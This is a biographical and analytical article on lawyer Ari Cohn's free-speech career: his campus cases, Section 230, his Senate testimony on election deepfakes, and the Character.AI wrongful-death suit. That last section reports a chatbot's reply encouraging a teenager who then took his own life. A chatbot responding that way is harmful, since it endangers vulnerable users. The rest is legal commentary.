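# Ari Cohn, First Amendment lawyer: his career and public positions

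## Education, campus cases and defamation practice, to 2021

Ari Cohn is a Chicago lawyer who works on free speech, defamation and the law of online platforms. Since 2026 he has worked for TechFreedom, a technology law and policy nonprofit in Washington. His colleagues announced his return in *First Amendment Gumbo*, an issue of TechFreedom's newsletter. He came from the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group that was called the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education when he first worked there. Some biographies, including the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering's speaker page, *Ari Cohn*, still list the FIRE job as his current one.

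| When | Post |
|---|---|
| 2011, until the fall | Legal fellow, FIRE |
| From fall 2011; end date unknown | Litigation associate, Mayer Brown, Chicago |
| Start date unknown; still in post in 2014 or later | Program officer, FIRE |
| By August 2017; end date unknown | Director, Individual Rights Defense Program, FIRE |
| Dates unknown; probably between 2018 and 2021 | Attorney, Office for Civil Rights, US Department of Education |
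| By January 2021 | Own law practice; adjunct fellow, TechFreedom |
| From about April 2021 | Free Speech Counsel, TechFreedom |
| By early 2025, until 2026 | Lead Counsel, Tech Policy, FIRE |
| Since 2026 | TechFreedom |

### Skokie, Illinois and Cornell

Cohn grew up in Skokie, a suburb of Chicago, and FIRE traced his interest in free speech to the town's most famous lawsuit. In 1977 a small neo-Nazi group, the National Socialist Party of America, planned to demonstrate there in uniform, with swastikas. Skokie had many Jewish residents, including a good number of Holocaust survivors. An Illinois court banned the demonstration, and the state's higher courts refused to suspend the order while the party appealed. In *National Socialist Party of America v. Village of Skokie*, the US Supreme Court held that Illinois had to provide immediate appellate review of such a ban or lift it during the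 appeal. The party later won in the Illinois courts, but it rallied in Chicago and never marched in Skokie. When FIRE later rehired Cohn, it joked that he hates Illinois Nazis, a line from *The Blues Brothers*, and quoted John Stuart Mill on how truth gains from its collision with error.

In FIRE's 2011 piece *Introducing Ari Cohn*, Cohn instead credited a professor at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign who lectured on the "marketplace of ideas" and sent him to find people who would challenge everything he thought he knew. He also mentioned colleagues whose universities had, in his view, violated their rights. The two accounts are compatible, but the professor is the one who reappears in Cohn's later writing.

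He earned a BA in political science and sociology from the University of Illinois in 2007 and graduated *cum laude* from Cornell Law School in 2010. He later made a career of contesting campus discipline, but he first saw it from the university's side. As an undergraduate he sat on the student conduct hearing committee and decided disciplinary cases, many of them about harassment or sexual assault. During law school he returned to Illinois for a semester to work full time in the university's legal office.

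Cohn first worked at FIRE in 2011, on a fellowship supported by Mayer Brown, the large firm that had already hired him, until he started at its Chicago office that fall. There he represented multinational companies in commercial litigation. He later returned to FIRE as a program officer, though FIRE's announcement does not give the date. He still held that title when FIRE drew up a staff list in 2014 or later. Peter Bonilla was then director of the Individual Rights Defense Program, which handles FIRE's caseload of students and professors in trouble over speech. Cohn had become a director by late August 2017, when Inside Higher Ed, a news site about universities, called him "a program director."

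The date he left FIRE is unknown. His author page on FIRE's site, *Ari Cohn*, lists a post from February 2018, and the next item, about an incoming chair of the Federal Communications Commission, is from his second period as a FIRE staff lawyer. The Daily Beast reported that he spent nearly six years at FIRE before opening his own practice. If he came back in 2013 or 2014, he would have left around 2019, but that date is only inferred from these figures.

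Cohn's Education Department job is even harder to place in his career, because no source gives its dates. TechFreedom's *Ari Cohn*, a biography on the Senate Rules Committee's website, lists him as a former attorney with the department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces anti-discrimination law in schools and universities that take federal money. TechFreedom's 2021 announcement of his hiring omits the job, as does The Daily Beast. The best clue is a one-line biography from Cohn's newsletter, copied in Sidestack's directory entry *Platforms & Polemics*. It lists his past employers, apparently from newest to oldest: TechFreedom, the Education Department, FIRE twice, and a big law firm. That order suggests but doesn't prove that he went to the department after running the FIRE program and before joining TechFreedom.

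### Campus cases at FIRE

As director, Cohn managed what FIRE calls direct advocacy. TechFreedom credits him with a record number of victories for students and faculty in that job but doesn't give the number. His posts from 2017 and 2018 are more informative about the work.

In August 2017, white nationalists marched in Charlottesville, Virginia, and people online began identifying them from photographs. One was a student at the University of Nevada, Reno, and more than 35,000 people signed a petition for his expulsion. Cohn responded in FIRE's *Public universities must resist pressure to discipline students for attending Charlottesville rally*. The First Amendment's free speech protections restrict government but not private companies. A public university is part of government, so it may not punish a student for constitutionally protected speech. Cohn argued that the university could not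 expel the student for attending the rally, just as it could not expel him for attending one in support of a presidential candidate.

He had little patience with the common reply that freedom of speech does not mean freedom from consequences. Private critics may name and denounce the marcher, and Cohn considered even the petition protected speech, but its signers wanted a consequence that a state body has no power to impose.

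The university refused to expel the student or end his campus job. The College Fix's *Public university refuses mob demands to expel student* quotes the university's president, Marc Johnson, as finding "no constitutional or legal reason" to do either. Cohn presented Reno as the model for other universities. He preferred its response to that of the University of Arkansas, which had announced that it was looking into whether a marcher photographed in one of its shirts was a student there. He wrote that investigating protected speech itself has a chilling effect. But The College Fix also noted that Johnson had told Reno's students to report "insensitive comments" to the university or the police. Cohn's post does not mention this instruction, though it deserved criticism by his own standard.

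Two weeks later, Kenneth Storey, a visiting assistant professor of sociology at the private University of Tampa, suggested online that Hurricane Harvey was karma for Texas's support of Donald Trump. He wrote this on a Sunday, and the university had dismissed him by Tuesday. Storey had no First Amendment claim against a private employer, so Cohn relied on the university's own promises. He wrote in FIRE's *On University of Tampa’s termination of Ken Storey* that private institutions cannot promise free expression and then drop the promise when it becomes inconvenient.

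Tampa's faculty handbook did contain the promise. Inside Higher Ed reported that it said professors who speak as citizens should be free from institutional censorship. The same passage asks them to show restraint and respect for the opinions of others, which a university could cite in its defense. Cohn did not address that language in his published remarks. Storey also taught at Hillsborough Community College, a public institution, which condemned his comments and said its ability to act was limited but, unlike Tampa, kept him on. Cohn attributed such differences partly to the lawsuits that public universities have to fear.

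A case at Iowa State University showed how much such a lawsuit can cost. It depended on the distinction between content-based restrictions and viewpoint discrimination, which recurs in most of Cohn's later work. A content-based restriction applies to speech because of what the speaker says. Most such restrictions must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest, tailor the rule narrowly to it and use the least restrictive means available. Few restrictions pass this test. Viewpoint discrimination, in which the government allows a subject but favors one side of the argument about it, is even worse.

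In 2012 Iowa State approved a T-shirt for its student chapter of NORML, a group that campaigns to legalize marijuana. The design replaced the O with the head of the university's mascot. According to FIRE, the university withdrew its approval after members of the public and state officials complained, tightened its trademark rules and rejected the group's later designs, including one that merely stated the chapter's support for legalization. Two of the chapter's officers, Paul Gerlich and Erin Furleigh, sued in July 2014 with FIRE's backing. A federal judge ruled for them in January 2016. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Iowa, agreed 2–1 in June 2017, as Foley (2018) reported for the Associated Press. Both courts also denied the administrators qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the right they violated was already clearly established.

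The university settled in January 2018. Gerlich and Furleigh received $75,000 each and their lawyers about $193,000 for the appeals, and in March the judge approved another $598,208 in fees and costs. Associated Press (2018) put the total at $940,000, not counting the work of the state's own lawyers. Robert Corn-Revere and two colleagues at Davis Wright Tremaine represented the students. Cohn commented on the case but was not counsel in it.

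In FIRE's *Iowa taxpayers watch their money go up in smoke over censorship*, Cohn commented that money is what makes the right worth having. He argued that if courts grant administrators immunity too readily, they will censor first and apologize later. But as his own headline indicated, state taxpayers were going to cover the bill, so the officials who rejected the shirts felt the penalty only indirectly. Cohn responded by urging taxpayers to complain, which is much weaker than the personal liability he was praising.

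On November 28, 2017, *The University Star*, a student newspaper at Texas State University, published a column in which Rudy Martinez argued that whiteness should be destroyed and told white readers that he hated them. The student body president demanded resignations and threatened the paper's funding. The university's president condemned the column, and the head of its journalism school set up a committee to examine the paper's editing. The *Star* fired Martinez two days after publication, and the dispute never reached a court.

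In FIRE's *Students, faculty, and administrators launch attack on Texas State University newspaper*, Cohn accepted that everyone on campus could criticize the column and that the paper could choose its own writers, but he objected to the threat to its funding. He addressed the strongest opposing argument, that students who must pay fees should not have to subsidize a paper they find hateful. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Rosenberger* (1995) and *Southworth* (2000), a public university that collects fees to support a range of student speech must distribute them without regard to viewpoint. A group that takes the money still speaks for itself, not for the university. Offended students could write a reply, or start their own paper and apply for the same funds.

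FIRE and two other groups wrote to the university. According to FIRE's *Texas State University, asked to protect student newspaper’s First Amendment rights*, by one of Cohn's colleagues, the university replied that nobody had cut the paper's funding and that it had dropped the idea of a committee, but it would not promise to reject a future cut. It also denied that the affair had chilled the paper, since the *Star* was still printing letters critical of the university's president. FIRE correctly responded that these letters did not show what the editors were now leaving out, and this is why a chilling effect is so hard to prove.

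FIRE's *Two universities stop censorial outrage mobs dead in their tracks* sets out a general theory that Cohn drew from cases like these. He argued that administrators who punish speakers in the hope of ending bad publicity teach the next online crowd that pressure works, and that the crowd moves on if they refuse at once. His examples were the University of Central Florida, which declined to discipline either a student who had mocked a "try a hijab on" booth or the student who wanted her expelled, and California State University, Dominguez Hills, which stood by a professor who had criticized Trump in a course handout. He also mentioned again the professor he had regularly disagreed with and learned most from. The theory is plausible, but Cohn was writing within days of both episodes, too soon to know whether refusal had worked. He had stronger evidence in the case of Essex County College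 in New Jersey, which had fired a professor after a television appearance and claimed to have received a flood of complaints. FIRE sued for the records, which showed no such flood.

Cohn wanted universities to use counterspeech instead, answering offensive speech with more speech. He told Inside Higher Ed that a university could publicly disagree with a professor and, in the same statement, affirm the professor's right to speak.

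### Defamation practice

After FIRE, Cohn opened his own practice in Chicago. Lawfare's *Ari Cohn* describes him as also being a senior adjunct fellow at TechFreedom in this period. During his later salaried jobs, he kept up a small pro bono practice for people facing what Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Ari Cohn* calls "abusive litigation" over their speech.

Most such suits allege defamation. A plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and injured their reputation. Opinions are not defamation, however insulting. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of any spite.

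These requirements are demanding, and a person with a weak claim will usually lose. But the defendant may spend years and a lot of money to win, and some plaintiffs sue for that reason. Lawyers call this a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. Many states have passed anti-SLAPP laws. New York's lets defendants get meritless claims over matters of public interest dismissed quickly, as ProPublica explained after a judge used it to throw out a suit over one of its articles. Free counsel still matters because defendants need a lawyer even to get a quick dismissal.

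Cohn's biographies name none of his clients and describe no outcomes, so readers cannot judge from them how many people he has defended or how well. He also publishes commentary in his newsletter, *Platforms & Polemics*. An archive of the newsletter lists a post titled "Defamation Dipshittery of National Magnitude", with the subtitle "John Ruiz continues to go big in the bad way".

Online defamation cases also involve Section 230, a 1996 US law under which online services are generally not liable for what their users post. Someone defamed by a post can therefore sue its author but usually not the site that hosts it. The protection extends beyond defamation. When a city attorney pressed the newsletter host Substack to take down an arrest report that a journalist had published there, the city's first letter did not mention Section 230, which would clearly have protected the company, according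 to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Anatomy of a censorship campaign*. Without that protection, a host would have good reason to remove anything that drew a threat, and complainants could get posts taken down without proving anything against the writer.

By early 2021, Cohn's main public subject was Section 230 and online speech. Between January and April, he discussed it on a television program and two podcasts, used a Lawfare piece to criticize *The Wall Street Journal*'s reading of the law, and argued in *The Salt Lake Tribune* that government should not promote "fairness" online. TechFreedom then hired him as its first Free Speech Counsel.

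## TechFreedom: platform law and the Senate testimony on AI in elections

Berin Szóka founded TechFreedom in 2010. Much of its work consists of amicus briefs, which advise a court on a case from outside the parties. It has filed them against Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, a California design code for social media and a Mississippi law on age verification. TechFreedom hired Cohn in 2021 to cover how the First Amendment applies online and whether platforms should bear more legal responsibility for what they host or refuse to host. He had already taken positions on both questions in articles he wrote with Szóka that year.

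### Section 230 and "fairness"

One of the articles was a reply to Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia. Hamburger (2021) argued in *The Constitution Can Crack Section 230* that Congress had emboldened private companies to censor speech, and that this raised constitutional problems that an ordinary regulation of commerce would not.

Szóka and Cohn (2021), in *The Wall Street Journal Misreads Section 230 and the First Amendment*, answered that he was blaming the wrong law. A website's right to remove posts comes from the First Amendment, as does a newspaper's right to reject an article. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to let a state force newspapers to carry other people's speech. Section 230, they argue, only lets sites get lawsuits over moderation dismissed sooner and more cheaply. Without it, a site with billions of posts could win every such suit and still find moderation too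 expensive to continue.

They also objected to Hamburger's remedy, which was for courts to read the statute narrowly so that it would not protect sites that remove posts because of the viewpoint they express. A site could then safely delete pornography but would have to go to court over deleting Holocaust denial or false claims about vaccines. The law would favor some kinds of moderation over others, which fits poorly with Hamburger's worry about government setting the agenda.

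In April, Szóka and Cohn applied the same reasoning in a Salt Lake Tribune commentary on a Utah bill that would have let people sue social media companies for moderating inconsistently. The governor had vetoed the bill, citing technical issues, but its sponsor planned a new version and called the companies' censorship "un-American and likely unconstitutional" (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2021). Szóka and Cohn pointed out that 22 of Utah's 24 Republican state senators had backed a Colorado baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. They argued that if a state could not make the baker express a message he rejected, it could not make a website carry one either.

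The comparison exposed an inconsistency, but it was weaker as a legal argument. The Supreme Court ruled for the baker because Colorado officials had shown hostility to his religion, and it did not decide the compelled speech question. A better precedent was a 1995 case in which the Court let the organizers of a Boston parade exclude a gay group's message. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court similarly described choices about which posts to include in social media feeds as protected editorial judgments, though it sent the cases back to the lower courts.

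A more serious objection concerns the posts platforms leave up. An article in Just Security accepts that private companies may exclude speech, but argues that the law has usually held people responsible for speech they choose to repeat or promote. A newspaper can be liable for printing a defamatory letter. Section 230 spares websites that liability, so it does more than speed up the dismissal of suits that would fail anyway. Cohn later acknowledged this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), when he called the statute a deliberate choice by Congress to treat the internet differently. The case for that choice is practical, and the First Amendment doesn't settle it.

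### The testimony of September 2023

By 2023 Congress was worried about deepfakes, synthetic or altered recordings that appear to show a real person saying or doing something. On September 12 Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and three colleagues from both parties introduced S. 2770, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. On September 27 she chaired a Senate Rules Committee hearing where Cohn testified against the bill.

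Cohn began his written testimony, *AI and the Future of our Elections* (2023), with *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received a military decoration. The government had asked the Court to treat false speech as a category outside the First Amendment, and the Court refused. Laws against fraud and perjury are different because they require a specific harm, such as a victim who relied on the lie and suffered from it.

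No opinion in *Alvarez* won a majority, but the plurality applied strict scrutiny. Justices Breyer and Kagan preferred intermediate scrutiny, a looser test, for lies about easily verified facts, but found that the law failed that test too.

Cohn then distinguished lies about how to vote from lies about candidates. The government can punish someone who knowingly gives voters a false date, place or method of voting. He cited the prosecution of Douglass Mackey, who posted on social media that people could vote by text message. He also cited cases over robocalls telling people in Black neighborhoods that police and debt collectors would use mail-in voters' personal information. Laws against lying about how to vote apply regardless of the technology, so he saw little need for new ones about AI.

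Lies about candidates and ballot issues are much harder to prohibit. Since *Alvarez*, courts have generally applied strict scrutiny to laws against such lies and struck them down. Minnesota defended its law by arguing that common sense shows false political ads can change votes, but a federal appeals court dismissed this as conjecture. Another appeals court rejected an Ohio law partly because it treated a lie about a candidate's shoe size the same as a lie about an important vote.

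S. 2770 would have barred anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio or visual media of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. It exempted satire, parody and news outlets that carried a disclosure. Candidates could sue for damages and an order to stop distribution. Cohn argued that the bill failed each part of strict scrutiny.

To show that a restriction on speech is necessary, the government must identify an actual problem and show that the restriction would address it. Cohn wrote that deepfakes had played no meaningful role in the 2020 election, and that the wider availability of AI tools since then proved only that deepfakes might matter later. This is a fair reading of the case law, but an uncomfortable one, because it would make legislators wait for a harm that they may not be able to undo after an election.

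The bill covered a video sent to a relative as well as an ad broadcast to millions, and it applied from the start of a campaign. It could also prohibit messages that were true overall. But it did not cover deceptive edits made without AI, so two edits from past presidential campaigns would have remained legal. In 2012 Mitt Romney's campaign cut a speech by Barack Obama so that he seemed to disparage business owners, and in 2020 Joe Biden's campaign spliced a Trump speech so that he seemed to call COVID-19 a hoax.

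Under strict scrutiny, Cohn can argue that a law is both too broad and too narrow, but expanding the law to fix the second problem would make the first worse. If Congress had covered every deceptive edit, it would have restricted far more political speech, including the Romney ad, which Cohn thought the government should not ban.

Cohn argued that counterspeech was a less restrictive alternative to the bill, because campaigns are closely watched and candidates can answer lies about themselves. He also warned that no reliable technology could tell whether media came from AI, so a candidate could use the bill to sue over almost any unwelcome video.

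Cohn was somewhat more open to labels, which do not prevent speech and therefore face a less demanding test. But he saw little value in S. 1596, a separate bill that would have required online political ads to disclose AI-generated images or video. Courts have approved disclosures that tell voters who is speaking or paying, but he thought the use of AI in an ad was no more relevant than the brand of camera, especially as ordinary editing software uses AI to correct color or remove noise. If nearly every ad carried a label, voters would learn nothing from it and the deceptive ads would not stand out.

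### The Bo Hines ad

Cohn's best example of a true message that the bill would prohibit came from a 2022 congressional primary in North Carolina. A television ad twice showed the Republican candidate Bo Hines appearing to say, "I'm a lot more liberal on certain social issues." According to Anderson's *Hines' challenge raises question*, the words came verbatim from a 2017 newspaper article about Hines, who was then playing football at Yale. Hines's campaign said that no recording of him saying them had been published, and asked television stations to take the ad down.

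Cohn used the case in a May 2024 letter to the committee, TechFreedom's *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024). Five other groups signed it, including FIRE, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The letter attributes the ad to Hines's opponent but, as Anderson reported, it came from Old North PAC, an outside group spending heavily to help her.

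Under the bill's definition, the analysis goes as follows:

1. **Is it the product of AI?** This is doubtful. Detection software called the video "suspicious", but a journalism professor thought it was slowed-down footage of the real Hines, and his campaign said an actor had supplied the voice. If they were right, the bill would not have applied at all.
2. **Does it appear authentic?** Assuming that AI did produce it, yes. It was meant to look like Hines talking.
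3. **Would it mislead a reasonable person?** The bill offers two ways to meet this requirement. One compares the viewer's impression with the "unaltered, original version", which is awkward here because the original was a printed quotation. The other asks whether viewers would believe that the video accurately shows speech or an appearance that never happened. Hines had spoken the words to a newspaper, but he had never appeared on camera saying them, so the ad probably qualifies.
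4. **Did the group knowingly distribute it to influence a federal election?** Yes, and it was not satire.

The bill would therefore probably have banned a synthetic version of the ad even though the quotation was accurate, while allowing the same group to print the quotation on the screen or have a narrator read it. Cohn considered this indefensible. But an accurate quotation can still mislead. Hines complained that the ad removed the context, and footage of a candidate apparently saying something to the camera suggests that he said it recently and publicly. In his 2026 brief, Cohn cited a new deepfake ad by Senate Republicans that used the Texas Democrat James Talarico's own words against him.

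### The case for regulation

Trevor Potter, a Republican former chairman of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), answered Cohn most directly. In *Statement of Trevor Potter* (2023), he argued that voters have their own First Amendment interest in being able to assess political messages, and that nobody has a right to defraud them. He proposed a narrow ban on the worst uses of AI, labels for other significant uses, and a stronger FEC.

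At the hearing, Potter accepted that Cohn's examples of spliced speeches were permissible politics, because the candidates had actually said the words. He wanted to stop people from inventing a candidate's words. The Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's hearing record, *AI and the Future of Our Elections* (2023), shows that he also doubted that counterspeech would work, because a candidate who denies making racist remarks is asking voters to disbelieve what they think they saw and heard. Cohn replied that a ban on deepfakes would presume the reliance and damage that fraud normally requires.

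Potter's distinction is clearer than the bill's definition, but the Hines ad is a hard case for it too. Hines had said the words, though the video of him saying them was fake. In his written statement, Potter discussed a similar ad, in which a super PAC used an AI voice to read a rival candidate's social media posts. He objected that listeners could have believed they were hearing the candidate. Potter, then, considered a fake recording of a candidate deceptive even when the words were accurate, while Cohn looked first at whether the message was true.

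Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of civil rights groups, was more concerned with who receives disinformation. In *Testimony of Maya Wiley* (2023), she cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's finding that Russian operatives had targeted African Americans more than any other group in 2016. She also described Facebook ads that falsely told Latino and Asian communities in Chicago that Biden was a communist. Some of the disinformation she described was about where or whether people could vote, and Cohn agreed that the government could punish that kind. The Chicago ads are a harder case for him because counterspeech works only if the other side knows about the lie and can reach the same people, and ads aimed at a small community make both less likely.

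Klobuchar said she wanted to ban only the most egregious fakes, such as a fake video of Elizabeth Warren saying Republicans should not be allowed to vote. Nearly 200,000 people saw it in a week. But she was receptive to Cohn's criticism of labels and agreed that a disclaimer on every ad would become meaningless.

The witnesses and senators also disagreed about how convincing deepfakes are. Senator Jeff Merkley cited a study in which 85 percent of viewers found them credible. Cohn cited one that found them no more persuasive than other manipulated media. Both findings can be true if other manipulated media are just as convincing. The 2021 paper that TechFreedom cited in the coalition letter is titled *Political Deepfakes Are As Credible As Other Fake Media And (Sometimes) Real Media*. That supports Cohn's objection to singling out AI, but it does not show that deepfakes are harmless.

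Senator Jon Ossoff asked Cohn whether government could regulate a realistic and deliberate fabrication of a candidate's words. Cohn said he agreed in principle but did not know how to write a law that would survive strict scrutiny, and he did not offer a draft of his own.

Cohn accepted only limited measures. He supported punishing knowing lies about voting procedure, and he suggested that Congress promote digital literacy, which research had linked to a better ability to spot deepfakes. He also noted that courts had hinted they might be more tolerant of restrictions just before an election, when there may be no time to reply. He did not say how many days this period would last, but he thought it was probably shrinking because corrections can spread online as fast as lies.

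### What happened next

The Rules Committee approved S. 2770 in May 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and the bill expired with that Congress. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there were still no federal rules on AI in elections as campaigns prepared for that vote. Courts instead tested Cohn's arguments in cases about state laws.

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, posted a fake campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California denounced it and in September signed two bills on election deepfakes. AB 2839 restricted their distribution, and AB 2655 required large platforms to remove them once they were reported. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed the bills. Newsom's office told Fortune (2024) that the laws protected democracy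 and left satire "alive and well".

Judge John Mendez disagreed and suspended AB 2839 that October (Los Angeles Times, *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads*, 2024). In August 2025, he ruled against AB 2655 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Later that month, he also ruled against AB 2839 (Mendez, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025).

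The AB 2839 decision is the better test of Cohn's testimony, and its reasoning is close to what he had told the Senate. Mendez found that the law discriminated by "content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). According to Kohls's lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Mendez also faulted California for choosing censorship over counterspeech and fact-checking, and found that the disclaimer it required on satire would "kill the joke".

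California's ban also applied only around elections, generally in the 120 days before one, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The court still ruled against it. But four months is a long time in a campaign, so the ruling is weak evidence of how a court would treat a ban covering only the last few days.

A court struck down AB 2655 under Section 230. California appealed, and in March 2026 Cohn, by then at FIRE, filed a brief for FIRE and TechFreedom. The state had argued that the law did not treat platforms as publishers because it left them no choice about the banned material. Cohn called this "chutzpah". He replied that publishers decide whether to remove someone else's post, and that a state cannot avoid Section 230 by making that decision for the platforms.

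Other rulings have been mixed. In September 2026, a federal judge in Montana ruled for a political action committee accused of violating that state's law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). Charles (2026), in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*, describes the law as a ban on undisclosed AI in political ads, so the decision also counts against some labeling rules. In Minnesota, a judge refused in January 2025 to suspend a deepfake law that Kohls and a state legislator had challenged. The judge based that decision on Kohls's standing and the legislator's delay in suing, so it did not establish that the law was constitutional.

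In July 2025 a federal appeals court reversed Mackey's conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knowingly joined a conspiracy, as the statute required. The court did not hold that the First Amendment protected his posts, so the ruling does not undermine Cohn's constitutional distinction. But his assurance that existing law would cover such lies looks weaker, because that statute does not apply to a person who posts them alone. Congress could fill the gap with the kind of ban on knowing lies about voting that Cohn considers constitutional.

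Evidence from the 2024 elections mostly supports his skepticism about deepfakes. His 2026 brief cites the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found that about half were not meant to deceive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The brief also cites a *New York Times* article called "The Year of the A.I. Election That Wasn't", but the article appeared in August 2024, more than two months before the presidential vote.

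These findings don't measure how many votes deepfakes changed, and a review of known examples will miss any that nobody detected. They are good evidence that the warnings of 2023 were exaggerated, but much weaker evidence about elections in which deepfake tools are better. But under strict scrutiny the government has to prove the danger, and so far that burden has helped Cohn's side.

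## FIRE: chatbots, state AI laws and the proposed federal moratorium

Cohn returned to FIRE between May 2024, when he was still writing to the Senate for TechFreedom, and early March 2025, when he appeared on FIRE's podcast as its lead counsel for tech policy. According to a profile at Georgetown's Berkley Center, he argued for free speech online to legislators, regulators, courts and the public. In FIRE's advertisement for a similar post, *Lead Counsel, Tech and Free Expression Policy*, the lead counsel reports to the legislative and policy director and works mainly on AI and social media.

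Some of Cohn's work at FIRE continued his earlier defense of content moderation. In FIRE's March episode, *A tech policy bonanza!*, he criticized Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. Carr had argued that platforms lose part of their Section 230 protection if they remove posts without acting in "good faith". Cohn replied that a court could not judge the good faith of a hate speech rule without replacing the platform's definition of hate speech with the government's. But most of his new arguments at FIRE were about AI.

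### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024, he took his own life after telling it that he wanted to "come home" and getting the reply "Please do, my sweet king." That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot, as well as its founders and Google, for negligence and wrongful death.

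The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed. She left open whether the output of Character.AI's large language model (LLM), which generates the chatbot's text, was speech, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at that stage.

Conway relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove hateful posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like Barrett's example than like an algorithm carrying out its owner's instructions.

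FIRE (2025) responded with an amicus brief on June 23, signed only by Cohn. He urged Conway to let the company appeal immediately. Parties normally have to wait until a case ends to appeal, but a judge can allow an earlier appeal on a disputed question of law if answering it would speed up the case.

Cohn argued that early rulings on a new technology can last for decades, citing *Zeran v. America Online*, the 1997 decision that set the usual reading of Section 230. The comparison is weaker than he made it sound. *Zeran* was influential because it came from a federal appeals court, whereas no other judge has to follow a district court that declined to decide.

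### The argument that chatbot output is speech

Cohn's brief doesn't claim that a chatbot has rights. It bases the First Amendment claim on two groups of people.

Developers write the code, select the training material, and use feedback and further training to get the kind of answers they want. Cohn compared them to the organizers of a Boston parade, whose choice of marchers affected the parade's message. In WORLD's *Tragic case asks whether First Amendment covers AI*, he said that AI is a conduit for human speech. On FIRE's *Tech check* podcast in July, he wondered where judges think LLMs come from.

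The other group is users, who decide what to ask, steer the conversation and have a right to receive information. Cohn pointed out that the First Amendment covers creating, distributing and consuming speech, so the government can't avoid the amendment by regulating an earlier step in the process.

He then asked what government could do if the First Amendment didn't cover any of this. It might require every AI system to omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, from a student's research. Incumbents might prohibit AI systems from producing campaign materials, which would hurt challengers who can't afford a large staff. This is the most persuasive part of the brief because it depends only on the danger of letting officials control what people can learn, not on whether a developer intended any particular sentence.

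Garcia's lawyers had disputed that there was any speaker. Bomboy (2025) recounts in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* that they cited a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had challenged a requirement to buy a business license. The appeals court refused to consider Blackie's own free speech rights because he was not a "person". The lawyers also argued that expression requires an intention to convey a message, and that an LLM has none. One of them, Matthew Bergman, told WORLD that the First Amendment "protects speech, not words."

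A technology law clinic at the University of Colorado had filed its own brief in March for three youth organizations. Grigic, in *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, gives its three arguments:

1. LLMs produce text by applying statistical methods to their training data, without human intent or expressive purpose.
2. Copyright law doesn't protect works that no human created, and the First Amendment shouldn't either.
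3. The court needed to establish the facts before it could resolve the constitutional question.

Cohn replied that the cat comparison missed the point because nobody in the case had claimed rights for the chatbot itself. He answered the objection about intent by citing Garcia's own complaint, in which she blamed the company's "deliberate programming decisions" and said it controlled all its characters. He thought that if the company controlled the output closely enough to be responsible for it, its choices were expressive.

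That doesn't quite follow, because a manufacturer can be responsible for a carelessly designed product without meaning to say anything through it. Bergman told Bloomberg Government that developers set some rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own" (*AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, 2025).

The clinic's weakest argument is its copyright analogy, which Cohn's brief doesn't address. Copyright gives authors control over copying, while the First Amendment also protects readers. Nobody can copyright a bare fact, but the government still can't freely ban people from publishing it.

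The request for a factual record is much harder to answer. Cohn called the issue one of "pure, abstract law", yet his argument about developers depends on what they did. Choosing to make a chatbot sound like a fictional queen is plainly expressive, but it is less obvious that every technical setting is. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took this position at a September 2026 panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do is expressive but rejecting the view that everything is speech.

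Cohn also faulted Conway for ignoring the developers' rights. That criticism seems unfair, because the defendants had raised only the rights of users, as Cohn conceded in a footnote.

### What follows if it is speech

Cohn ended his brief by calling the First Amendment question "dispositive", meaning it would decide the lawsuit. He cited decades of rulings in which courts refused to hold broadcasters, publishers and musicians liable for how audiences reacted to their work. If courts abandoned that rule for AI, he argued, developers would limit their systems to the blandest ideas, fit for the most sensitive users. On the podcast he added that, in most states, suicide generally breaks the chain of causation needed for liability.

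Eugene Volokh of Stanford's Hoover Institution made a similar argument. He told Bloomberg Government that *Romeo and Juliet* portrays teenage suicide romantically, and that he didn't think a jury should decide whether that was unreasonable.

But the law professor Mary Anne Franks pointed out in the same article that some speech is unprotected, including incitement, threats and sexual exploitation. One of Cohn's own arguments supports her. He wrote that people could not sue over defamatory AI output unless it was speech, which implies that output can be speech and still create liability.

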